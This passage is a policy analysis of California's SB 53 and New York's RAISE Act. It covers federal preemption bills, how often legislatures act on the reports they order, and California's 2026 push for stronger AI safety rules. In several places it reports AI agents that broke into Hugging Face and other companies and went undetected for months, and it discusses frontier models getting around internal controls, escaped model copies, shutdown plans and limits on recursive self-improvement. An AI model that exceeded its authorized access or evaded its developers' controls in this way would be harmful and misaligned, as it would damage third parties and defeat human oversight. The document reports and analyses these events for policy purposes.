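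The ban removes a possible source of stronger rules, but probably not an important one. Cities have sometimes acted before the state. San Francisco banned plastic shopping bags from large supermarkets in 2007, seven years before California passed a statewide ban. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so one city's rule could have reached two leading developers. But testing a frontier model takes specialists whom few cities employ, and a company can move an office across a city boundary much more easily than it can leave the California market. The main proposals for stronger rules in 2026 came from Governor Newsom, state legislators and members of Congress.

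SB 53's ban on local rules matters more if those officials do nothing. Without it, San Francisco's supervisors or voters might have required audits when the state would not, and legislators could have seen how audits worked in practice. The RAISE Act has no similar ban, although a New York court could still strike down a city rule that conflicted with state law.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

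Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

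The order authorizes federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws the administration sees as hindering innovation, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, which also predicted legal challenges to the order itself. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration would have to persuade a court that SB 53 or the RAISE Act violated the Constitution or conflicted with an existing federal law. Until then, developers must keep filing reports and officials must keep reviewing them.

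In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. It argued that states should not regulate AI development because such development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, but most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act concerns development.

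The draft Great American AI Act, which followed in June, would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could preempt the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would also affect other state laws, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

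The draft would let states regulate what happens after a model's release, but the distinction between before and after release would be hard to apply to incident reports. California might still be able to require a report when a released model injured a customer. It would probably lose the power to require reports about models that companies were still testing, such as the one behind most of the July break-in.

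Three years is also a long time in AI development. If the computing power used to train leading systems keeps doubling about every six months, the largest training run will use about 64 times as much by the time the states regain their powers.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says the aim is a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules.

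California could make a weak argument that SB 53's duties are not "new", since they were in force before the bill. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause also bars states from enforcing laws, not just adopting them, which would make little sense if it exempted every existing law.

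### What preemption would do to the reviews

Neither federal proposal would forbid a state to study AI or advise its own legislature, because the preemption clauses concern duties on developers and the reviews place duties on state officials. SB 53 also provides that if part of the law is invalid, the rest survives. The reviews could therefore continue, but with much less evidence and fewer possible results. The table assumes that the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced and that courts applied it to existing state laws.

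| State review or power | Likely position under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services' incident summary | Still due every year, but developers would no longer have to send the office reports |
| Department of Technology's advice on definitions | Still due every year, but the definitions would govern few enforceable duties |
| California Attorney General's summary of employees' reports | Could continue, because the bill does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects closed to states |
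| CalCompute study | Unaffected |
| DFS office's annual report | Could continue, using public information and anything developers volunteered |
| DFS office's power to add reporting rules | Blocked for incidents and catastrophic risk |

Even the Attorney General's summary would be less useful. Employees could still report a grave danger to the public, but any reports that a company had broken SB 53's transparency rules would be about rules the state could no longer enforce.

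In return, the bill would let state attorneys general sue under the federal law and opt in to receive developers' incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. California's Attorney General might learn more about incidents than the state does now, because the federal definitions are broader. Legislators might not benefit, since the bill does not provide for sharing the reports with them and limits access to people with "a specific need to know."

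The FRONTIER Act would also create federal reviews, one of them stronger than anything in SB 53. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, then review them every year and update them as necessary. These requirements would bind developers without another vote in Congress. New York's DFS office has no comparable power over safety standards. The Under Secretary would also have to send Congress an anonymized incident report every year, starting by 1 January 2028.

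The value of this exchange would depend on how officials used the power. An Under Secretary could require strict safeguards nationwide, or could set minimal requirements that states would be unable to strengthen with their own. LawAI called the Great American AI Act draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it unchanged. It recommended a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

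None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees on 23 July. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and send it to the president first.

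Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the next Congress want stricter AI rules, but that the president, who favors light regulation, could veto any bill. Supporters of strict rules may therefore have to offer preemption to win the president's signature. California's and New York's first reports could affect that bargain, because useful evidence would strengthen the states' case for keeping their laws and empty reports would help those who want to replace them.

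## What happened to earlier reports that legislatures ordered

The first reports under SB 53 are due in January 2027 and the first under the RAISE Act a year later, so for now the best guide to their likely effect is what happened to earlier reports that legislatures ordered. An agency may never file its report, legislators may not read it, or they may read it and leave the law unchanged. Researchers have measured each of these problems, but usually in different sets of reports, so the figures can't be combined into a single success rate.

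### Late and missing reports

California agencies rarely file required reports on time. CalMatters found that of 867 reports due between 1 January and 9 December 2024, agencies had filed only 138 with the Legislative Counsel. Of those, 68 were late, so 70 reports, or 8 percent of those due, were filed on time. In an earlier count, for the year to February 2024, CalMatters found more than 70 percent of 1,118 reports missing.

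These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Some agencies told CalMatters that they had finished their reports but not filed them properly, and nobody knows how many of the missing reports this explains. Some legislators also receive reports through their committees. Still, a report missing from the public register is hard for an outsider or a newly elected legislator to find.

At the 2024 rate, there would be about a 78 percent chance that none of SB 53's three annual reports reached the register on time, assuming the reports are independent of each other. The real odds of on-time reports are probably better, because SB 53 has drawn far more attention than most laws with reporting duties and legislators have funded the Department of Technology's report.

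A 2025 bill, AB 733, would have required every agency to send the Legislature a list of its overdue reports each April, with an explanation for each (CalMatters, *AB 733*). It would also have let the Legislature withhold money from agencies that filed late. Legislators already control agencies' budgets, so the list would probably have mattered more than the power to withhold money.

No comparable count appears to exist for New York. The best recent figures for Congress come from the Congressional Data Coalition's *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026), which compared the official list of reports Congress has ordered with a public repository that began accepting deposits in October 2023. The list contained 3,297 reporting duties, and the repository contained 1,057 reports. The coalition used a language model to match reports to duties, checked the matches against legal citations and agency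 names, and found at least one report for 266 duties, or 8 percent.

Agencies did not necessarily ignore the other 92 percent, because the law exempts many reports from the repository and some fell due before it existed. The official list is also incomplete, since 395 of the deposited reports matched nothing on it. The coalition concludes that use of the repository is at an early stage.

Congress also orders more reports than agencies can easily track. *Defense Management* (2022), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that new reporting requirements for the Defense Department rose from 513 in 2000 to 1,429 in 2020. Officials could take three to six months to identify the reports that new laws required and assign them to someone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act at least name the agency responsible for each report.

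The evidence on lateness is better for the European Union, because its auditors examined a defined sample. The European Court of Auditors' *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018) covers 133 reviews of existing laws that four departments of the European Commission, the EU's executive, carried out or owed between 2013 and 2016. The Commission, which also proposes new laws, was late with 69 of the 85 reviews whose punctuality the auditors assessed, by just over a year on average. Full evaluations took even longer, partly because member states were slow to apply the laws or send in data.

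Without a legal deadline, a review may never happen. *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission* (Van Voorst, 2018) found that the Commission had never evaluated 58 percent of the major EU laws passed from 2000 to 2004, and recommended putting evaluation clauses in more laws. An order to report therefore has some value, even if the report comes late.

A short delay can make a report useless. In 2016, California exempted some farm vehicles from inspection and told the Highway Patrol to report on the results by 1 January 2022. The Highway Patrol finished its report in October 2021, but legislators did not receive it until August 2022, one day after they voted to renew the exemption. Tom Lackey, the Assembly member who wrote both bills, told CalMatters that the report "could've changed the bill".

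A report can also become less useful before it is published. California let counties switch to elections with mailed ballots and voting centers, and ordered the Secretary of State to report on each election within six months. The reports on the 2020 election appeared in 2022. By then the state had decided to mail every voter a ballot, so other counties had less to learn from the reports. An annual report on AI faces the same risk, because companies may have replaced the models it describes before legislators read it.

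### How often legislators respond

Nobody systematically tracks whether legislators read the reports they order. In *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981), GAO complained that Congress did not follow up on late reports or monitor how its members used the ones it received. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as committee agendas and questions to ministers or officials.

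The European auditors searched the agendas and minutes of committees for 77 of the Commission's reports. Within six months of publication, the European Parliament had reacted to 17 of them (22 percent) and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had reacted to 27 (35 percent). The auditors acknowledged that these counts miss some use. For example, a legislator might cite a report at a hearing two years later, when a related bill comes up.

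Zwaan, van Voorst and Mastenbroek (2016), in *Ex post legislative evaluation in the European Union*, searched the questions that members of the European Parliament put to officials for mentions of 220 evaluations. Members had asked about 16 percent of them, or about 35. This measure is narrow because a member can use an evaluation without asking a question about it. Members who did ask were mostly pressing for new policies rather than holding the Commission to account for old ones.

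The best predictor of a question was how much the Parliament and the Commission had fought over the law when it was passed. If American legislators behave similarly, the RAISE Act's report may get more attention than most. Legislators who gave up the ban on risky releases to reach a deal with Governor Hochul would have a reason to look for evidence that they had been right to want it.

California has no similar study, but the signs are not encouraging. Some legislators and their advisers told CalMatters that they consider the public register unreliable and seldom use it. They said they get information from committees, agencies and the Legislature's own analysts instead. The Assembly speaker also disbanded a committee that oversaw how well laws worked, and a budget subcommittee took over its duties. The committee had held one oversight hearing in 2022 and three in 2023.

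### How often recommendations become law

Two European figures seem to contradict this picture. The auditors found that 27 of the 32 new legislative proposals in the Commission's 2017 program drew on earlier reviews. Of 29 impact assessments (studies of a planned law's likely effects) from 2014 to 2016, 23 referred to an earlier review or had a good reason not to.

But these figures show how many new proposals followed a review, not how many reviews led to a proposal, which is the number that matters for SB 53. The Commission can also turn its own findings into a bill, while California's Department of Technology has to persuade a legislator to introduce one.

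Even with this advantage, the Commission sometimes ignored its own work. In a review published in November 2013, it acknowledged that laboratory tests of car emissions might not reflect real driving, so cars on the road could exceed the legal limits. Its impact assessment for a new vehicle emissions law, published two months later, did not take this finding into account. In September 2015 the public learned that Volkswagen had programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. The Commission's review had identified the weakness that made the cheating possible but had not uncovered the cheating itself, so acting on the review might not have prevented the scandal.

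Van Voorst found that the Commission's use of evaluations depended heavily on its political priorities. Evaluations in fields high on its agenda seemed far more influential than those in other fields. This suggests that a report mostly helps people who already want to act, though officials may also make evaluations more useful when they know somebody is waiting for them.

The best long-run record of what happens to recommendations is for those made to Congress. GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* (2026) counts more than 1,150 since 2000, of which nearly 80 percent are closed. GAO also closes recommendations that are no longer relevant, so a closed one did not necessarily become law. On 9 April 2026, 277 were still open, more than half of them for over five years. Congress had fully dealt with only 11 in about a year, although members had introduced bills that would at least partly address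 103 of the others.

Congress took more than 17 years to act on one of the 11. In January 2008, GAO advised Congress to require closer control of the cost of experimental Medicaid programs, which it did in July 2025. Persistence eventually worked because the basic problem stayed the same, but advice on which AI models to regulate would be obsolete long before 17 years had passed.

### Four reports in California

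Four examples from California show how a report can influence a law or fail to. The table lists the change most often associated with each.

| Report | Who wrote it | Did it contain draft law? | Who promoted the change? | Would it probably have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of high-risk automated decision systems | Department of Technology | No | No resulting bill is known | There is no known change |
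| Data breach report, 2013 | Attorney General's office | Apparently not | Attorney General Kamala Harris | Yes. The bill had already passed one house |
| Annual reports on police stops | An appointed advisory board | Apparently not | Assembly member Chris Holden | Unclear, but the data helped to justify it |
| Antitrust study, 2022 to 2026 | California Law Revision Commission | Yes | Unions, consumer groups and small-business advocates | Possibly, but later or in a different form |

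A 2023 California law, AB 302, orders the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or propose to use. These are computer systems that assist or replace human judgment in important decisions, such as who receives benefits. The department published its first inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System*, in January 2025 and listed none.

The department had relied on the agencies' own answers. CalMatters asked the department's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, whether algorithms at the state's employment and corrections departments qualified as "high-risk". He replied that agencies had to interpret the law for themselves and said, "I only know what they report back up to us". An agency that interpreted "high-risk" narrowly could therefore keep a system off the list without the department knowing.

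The second inventory, *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June 2026, more than five months after the 1 January deadline given in the department's own *Frequently Asked Questions*. It was much better than the first. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the inventory listed six systems, some of which agencies had already been using the year before. The six include tools for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend and for assessing whether unemployment claims are fraudulent, the kinds of system that reporters had asked Porat about.

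Researchers who had requested the data behind the first inventory argued in CalMatters (2026) that the episode shows why regulation through transparency will fail. Their criticism of the first inventory is fair, but the second inventory suggests that outside pressure can improve a weak report. The improvement took 17 months, and there is no sign yet that the list has led to a change in the law.

The same department will write SB 53's advice on definitions, and it will again depend on what it is told voluntarily, this time by AI companies. The Assembly's privacy committee also receives the inventory and has handled SB 53, so at least some of the same legislators have seen the results of the department's reliance on self-reporting.

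**Data breaches.** Since 2012, California has required companies and state agencies to tell the Attorney General about data breaches affecting more than 500 residents. Attorney General Kamala Harris published the first summary of these reports in July 2013. InfoLawGroup's *10 Years After SB 1386, California Attorney General Issues First Ever Report* (2013) notes that it covered 131 breaches at 103 organizations. The law apparently did not require her to publish a summary.

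A year later, Harris's office credited the report with two changes in the law. One was SB 46 of 2013, which required companies to notify people when someone stole the login details for their online accounts, according to *Attorney General Kamala D. Harris Releases Data Breach Report* (2014). This would be a good precedent for SB 53, because officials collected incident reports, found a gap in the law and got legislators to fill it.

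The dates do not support that account, because SB 46 passed the Senate on 16 May 2013 (LegiPlex), about two months before the report came out. A Senate analysis from the previous day (California Legislature, 2013) justified the bill by citing well-known thefts of passwords from internet companies, including LinkedIn. The bill hardly needed more evidence, since the final votes were 38 to 0 and 77 to 0, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2013).

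The reporting requirement may still have helped. The Attorney General's office received breach reports throughout 2012 and could have learned from them before it published anything. The Senate's analysis quoted the Attorney General's views on identity theft, and Dorsey & Whitney (2013), another law firm, noted that she supported the bill. Most plausibly, the incident reports informed an official who was already campaigning for the change. If so, the requirement helped by giving data to a senior official with political influence, and the published summary mattered little.

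**Police stops.** California's *AB 953*, a 2015 law, requires police to record details of every stop. It also created an advisory board to analyze racial profiling and publish findings and recommendations every year. The board includes academics, advocates and people from the justice system, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

The board's data reached legislators. AB 2773, which took effect in 2024, requires officers to give the reason for a stop before asking questions. American Police Beat (2024), a trade magazine, described the law as a response to data on racial disparities and cited the board's finding that Black people made up 5 percent of the population but nearly 13 percent of traffic stops. The magazine also cited research by a San Francisco civic group. Police conduct was already a major political issue, so Holden, the bill's author, might have written it without the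 board, but he would have had weaker evidence.

The board is pessimistic about the law's larger aim, which was to reduce profiling. A draft section of its 2026 report, *State and Local Policies* (2025), says that disparities persist "despite a decade of analysis and recommendations". The board is still asking legislators to limit pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation as an excuse to investigate something else (*Recommendations and Best Practices*, 2026). According to the Public Policy Institute of California (2026), the first study of whether the disparities had narrowed appeared in March 2026, more than ten years after the law passed. AB 2773 was therefore a modest result from a detailed and well-publicized set of reports.

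The **Law Revision Commission** has by far the best record of the four. Since 1954 it has sent the Legislature 436 recommendations with draft bills, and legislators have enacted 405 of them (more than 92 percent) in whole or substantial part, according to the California Law Revision Commission's *2025-2026 Annual Report (Staff Draft)* (2026). Legislators enacted none in 2025.

Much of the commission's work is uncontroversial. Its current projects include reorganizing the statutes on toxic substances without changing their meaning, and replacing outdated terms for people with disabilities. It can generally study only topics the Legislature has approved. These conditions make a high success rate much easier to achieve.

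The commission's antitrust study is a better test, because powerful groups opposed the result. California's main antitrust law covered companies that conspired with each other but not a single company that abused its dominance. In 2022, legislators unanimously asked the commission to study the law. The study took three years and included 18 public meetings, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2026). Assembly member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry then introduced a bill that used the commission's wording on single companies verbatim.

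The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had also opposed SB 53. In August 2026, the Senate amended the wording to remove the right of injured people and businesses to sue directly under the new ban, leaving enforcement to the Attorney General and district attorneys (Morgan Lewis' *California Senate Strips Private Right of Action from Proposed Antitrust Single-Firm Conduct* (2026)). CalMatters reported that the compromise helped the bill reach the governor.

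Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) called it a hollow victory for some of its biggest supporters. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth*, one of the bill's sponsors complained that a late amendment would also let a company excuse harm in one market by pointing to benefits in another.

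The commission's success rate doesn't reflect this kind of loss, because the commission counts a proposal as enacted if legislators adopt a "substantial part" of it. Still, California now bans conduct that it had permitted since 1907. Forty-five other states already had such a ban, and legislators knew about the gap before they ordered the study, so they might eventually have passed a law without it. The commission gave them a draft to start from and years of public debate to draw on.

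### Why success rates can mislead

Legislatures order some reports because they plan to legislate and need advice, and others to avoid a decision. CalMatters observed that ordering a report in place of a bill is sometimes a way to postpone a difficult issue. Because legislatures do not choose at random which subjects to study, the difference between the commission's 92 percent and the European Parliament's 16 percent does not by itself show that draft bills work.

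Suppose, for example, that a legislature orders 50 reports on subjects where it plans to act and 50 on subjects it wants to put off. With or without the reports, it will pass laws on 40 of the first group and 5 of the second. A researcher would find that 45 percent of the reports preceded a new law, although none of them caused one. If the legislature had ordered 10 reports of the first kind and 90 of the second, the rate would have been 17 percent, even though the reports would still have had no effect.

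The mistake can also make reports seem less effective than they are. If reports on postponed subjects doubled the number of new laws from 5 to 10, 80 percent of the reports would still appear to have failed.

The dates partly help with this problem. They weaken the claim that Harris's report produced SB 46, and they support Lackey's claim that the late Highway Patrol report could have changed his bill. But Lackey already intended to renew the exemption, and his account of what he would have done is only one legislator's recollection. It would be more convincing to compare subjects on which legislators ordered reports with similar subjects on which they didn't, but nobody appears to have done so.

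SB 53's advice on definitions looks more like a report meant to postpone a decision than the antitrust study does. The advice replaced the Attorney General's power to change one of the definitions, while the antitrust study began with a unanimous request for proposed reforms. But legislators paid for the definitions advice and have taken up AI again every year since 2024, so they may still want to use it.

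### How the AI reports compare

The evidence is too thin to prove which features make a report effective, but a few recur in the reports that legislators used. These reports arrived before the decision, proposed a specific change, and relied on facts that the people under scrutiny did not control. Someone with political influence then promoted a bill.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set dates of 1 January for all five of their reports, which suits both legislatures. California's legislature normally stops accepting new bills in late February, and New York's does most of its work between January and June. If the Department of Technology were as late with its advice as it was with its second inventory, California's legislators would receive it in June. They could then act that year only by amending an existing bill, as Wiener did with SB 53 in July 2025.

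The table rates the reports on the other features.

| Report | Must it propose changes? | Does it use facts that AI companies do not control? | Is anyone likely to promote a bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Technology's advice | Yes, if it thinks the definitions need updating | Partly. Outsiders can comment, but companies can keep training figures secret | Unclear |
| Office of Emergency Services' incident summary | No | Very little. Developers decide which events to report | Unclear |
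| California Attorney General's whistleblower summary | No | Yes. Employees can contradict their employers | Yes. The Attorney General can support bills, as Harris did |
| CalCompute plan | Yes | Yes, though it mostly concerns public computing | Yes, but the state has apparently not paid for the study |
| DFS office's annual report | Yes, if it thinks the law needs updating | Partly. The office can add information from other sources | Probably. Governor Hochul has said she wants to build on the act |

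New York's report does best overall, but legislators will not see it until 2028. The incident summary does worst because, like the first inventory of automated systems, it depends on organizations to decide whether their own conduct meets a legal definition.

The whistleblower summary resembles the data breach reports. Even if the published version contains almost nothing, the Attorney General will have read the complaints behind it. The Attorney General can then press for a change without revealing who made the complaints, though that influence depends on who holds the office.

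Unlike California or New York, Congress sometimes attaches a consequence to a missing report. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) describes laws that let an agency waive sanctions or move money between programs only after it has sent Congress a report or notice. This gives the agency its own reason to file. California could, for example, have let the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard only after the office had filed that year's incident summary.

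The Department of Technology could improve its report without any new law. Van Voorst found that outside consultants wrote better evaluations than the Commission's own staff, and the department has money for consultants. The department could also attach draft wording for any definition it wants to change, as the Law Revision Commission does. Section 22757.14 doesn't prevent this, and each of the three definitions is only a sentence or two long.

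## Do the reviews depend on political will? The test of 2026

The record of earlier mandates suggests that reports mostly help people who already want to change the law. A skeptic could turn this into an argument that California's reviews are pointless:

1. The reviews do not change any developer's duties by themselves.
2. Legislators act on a report only when they already want to act.
3. Legislators who want to act would pass the same law, at the same time, without the report.
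4. So the reviews add nothing.

The conclusion depends on the third step, which is easy to skip. A report that is useless in years when legislators don't want to act may still affect what they pass, or how soon, in years when they do.

California's experience in 2026 is a useful test. Between August and November, before the first of SB 53's reports was due, the state moved toward much stronger rules.

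### How strong each premise is

The first premise is correct. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office listed the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness" and described them as updates to the law (Governor of California (2025)). That description overstates the recommendations, since the department must advise on only three definitions and the Legislature has to adopt any change.

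The second premise is roughly right, but legislators aren't simply willing or unwilling. Many would support a change if someone else drafted it, or if opponents could no longer call it premature. Occasionally a report might change a legislator's mind, as Tom Lackey said the late Highway Patrol report could have done.

The third premise is the weakest, because even legislators determined to act have to decide what to write. Suppose they are willing to strengthen SB 53 in three of the next ten years. If a good proposal is ready, they pass it that year. If not, they order a study that takes a year, and half the time they lose interest before it is finished. Having proposals ready would therefore produce three changes to the law instead of one or two, each a year sooner. The skeptic would be right that the reports achieve nothing in the other seven years, but would still underestimate their total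 value.

The reviews could matter for two other reasons, even if they produce no good proposal. Their fixed dates bring the subject back every January, even in years when AI has dropped out of the news. Officials who must report every year also have to learn the subject, so legislators can consult them at any time. For example, legislators funded a permanent manager at the Department of Technology, who will be available whether or not anyone reads the department's report.

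The opposite worry is that a pending review could give legislators a reason to wait, which would make the reviews worse than having none. A legislator who wants to avoid a vote can say that the department will report in January and, because the review is annual, can say the same thing the next year.

Newsom's office has already defended SB 53 on the grounds that it can be updated. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Senator Wiener said Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. SB 53 had not been updated at that point, but a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

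### OpenAI's request in August

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's chief executive was the first to ask for new rules, calling on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

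Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that, besides monitoring of models in training, OpenAI wanted stronger cybersecurity "throughout the model-development lifecycle" to stop frontier models from getting around a company's internal controls. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 only a year earlier.

This episode supports the skeptic's view. OpenAI changed its position because of an accident and proposed wording for an amendment more than four months before any official report was due.

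The request came ten days before that year's session ended on 31 August, which left too little time to amend a contested law. Legislators had not changed SB 53's incident definitions by the time Newsom took up the issue in September. They could have used the Department of Technology's pending report as an excuse to wait, but nobody appears to have argued for that, so the lack of time explains the delay better.

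### Newsom's order and the bill he had vetoed

On 17 September Newsom raised the possibility of a special legislative session. The next day he ordered the Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a reversal, because parts of it came from SB 1047, a tougher bill that Newsom had vetoed.

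SB 1047 would have required developers to have a shutdown switch, undergo outside audits, and report incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Eight members of Congress from California intervened in the debate over the bill.

The table follows the main ideas from that bill to the report that Newsom's order produced.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as signed | November 2026 report |
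|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Every year from 2030 | None | At every stage from training to deployment |
| Shutting down models | Developers must be able to do it | Developers must disclose whether they can | No specific duty | Developers need verified shutdown plans, and the state can order a shutdown |
| Reports of incidents that hurt nobody | Yes, if they raised the risk of a critical harm | In some cases | Only certain kinds of deception | Broader than in SB 53 |
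| Minimum safety standards | A general duty of reasonable care | None | None | The state sets them |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | No limit | No limit | The state can cap it |

The proposals on the first three subjects largely restore what Newsom or the Legislature had rejected. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis stressed that the draft of SB 53, unlike SB 1047, required only disclosure about shutdown. A year later, Newsom was asking how to require the ability to shut models down.

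When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked the experts whose report later shaped SB 53 for "workable guardrails" (Governor of California (2024)). In 2026 he again relied on a temporary panel, but gave it two months.

The order's preamble mentions attempts to make biological weapons with AI, agents that hacked other companies undetected for months, and calls from within the industry to slow down. It praises SB 53 but does not mention the Department of Technology's annual advice, which was due 15 weeks later. Newsom could have asked the department to widen that advice, but he went to its parent agency instead, probably because the advice covers only definitions and because he wanted an answer before leaving office in January.

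### SB 813 and AB 1405

Earlier in September, Newsom had signed two laws about the people who check AI companies' work. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

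In its analysis of SB 813, an Assembly committee called the verification organizations "effectively super-auditors" because they could judge whether a model went beyond the legal minimum (California State Assembly). Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish application rules for these organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to complete its first tasks under the auditor law.

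Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, which is why Newsom asked in his order about adding that duty. According to a 2025 California Senate analysis, the auditor register is meant to identify reliable auditors in case a later law requires audits. The register therefore addresses the objection to SB 53's audit clause that there were too few qualified auditors. If legislators passed an audit requirement in 2027 and it took effect in January 2028, the register would be about a month old.

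The bills also suggest that the summer's attacks were not legislators' only reason for acting, since Bauer-Kahan's bill was already before the Senate in 2025. But the attacks may have made it easier to pass. OpenAI announced its support for both bills in September, along with two others on children's use of chatbots and on biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

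SB 53's reviews played no visible part in either law. The laws are more likely to influence the reviews, because certified verifiers could eventually give the Department of Technology and the Office of Emergency Services facts that companies do not control.

### The state's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, but it is uncertain whether the suit relies on SB 53. The law would be an awkward basis for a complaint about missing safeguards, since it lets each company choose its own safeguards. A claim that OpenAI failed to report the attack would also be difficult, because the Office of Emergency Services had told legislators that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

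SB 53 would help the state more if OpenAI had broken a promise in its frontier AI framework, for example about how it protects its test environments, or had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Even then the penalty would be modest, because legislators cut the maximum for the most destructive events from $10 million in the original draft to $1 million, according to the San Francisco Public Press. General laws on negligence and unfair business practices might be more useful to the state.

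The legal basis matters for judging SB 53 as a whole but not for judging its reviews. If Bonta's lawyers used a broken promise, it must have come from the duty to publish a framework, because no annual report existed yet.

### What the November report proposes

The Government Operations Agency published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Newsom released the report in Washington and urged Congress and the president to adopt its framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

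The most basic proposal is for the state to set minimum safety standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, describes this as authority for the state to create mandatory standards (Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026)). If legislators gave an agency that authority, it could raise the standards without a new statute. California would then have a stronger rule-making power than New York, whose DFS office can add reporting requirements but not safeguards.

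The report also proposes changing which companies SB 53 covers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, suggests that a company could count as a large frontier developer if it invests heavily in AI research, whatever its revenue. This would extend the law to laboratories that raise billions of dollars but sell almost nothing. The Department of Technology is supposed to consider changes of this kind, so legislators will have a proposal on the subject even if the department's first report recommends nothing.

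Independent specialists would test and verify models during training, development and deployment. Some would work inside the companies' labs, according to Woodside. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised this part of the report but pointed out that it leaves legislators to decide who selects and pays the verifiers.

That decision could determine how useful the testing is. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) explains that AI evaluators currently audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. A verifier that a company can replace after a bad result has a reason to be lenient. The state could instead assign verifiers and charge the companies a fee, but it would then have to find enough verifiers.

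Companies would need plans for containing and shutting down their models, and an independent party would have to verify that the plans work. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Woodside says the state could also require a company to correct a problem.

A company can stop a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or easily stop a copy that has escaped to someone else's machines. The state also has to know about an emergency before it can order a shutdown. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May and the state apparently did not hear about it, so the shutdown power the report proposes would have been of little use in 2026 without the broader incident reporting it also proposes.

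The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. It would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and would require companies to disclose more about how far they automate their research. The governor's summary describes a power to set limits, which officials might use strictly or hardly at all, though Bullock described it as a ban.

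If legislators copied the words "without human input" into a statute, a company whose AI did nearly all the work could have one engineer approve each design and argue that the limit did not apply. A rule based on how much of the research AI performs would be harder to avoid, but compliance would also be harder to measure. AVERI wants verifiers to make monitoring steps toward self-improvement their first priority.

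SB 53 does not require any of its annual reports to address this danger. Companies are most likely to mention it in their confidential summaries of risks from internal use, because they would use AI to design new models inside their laboratories.

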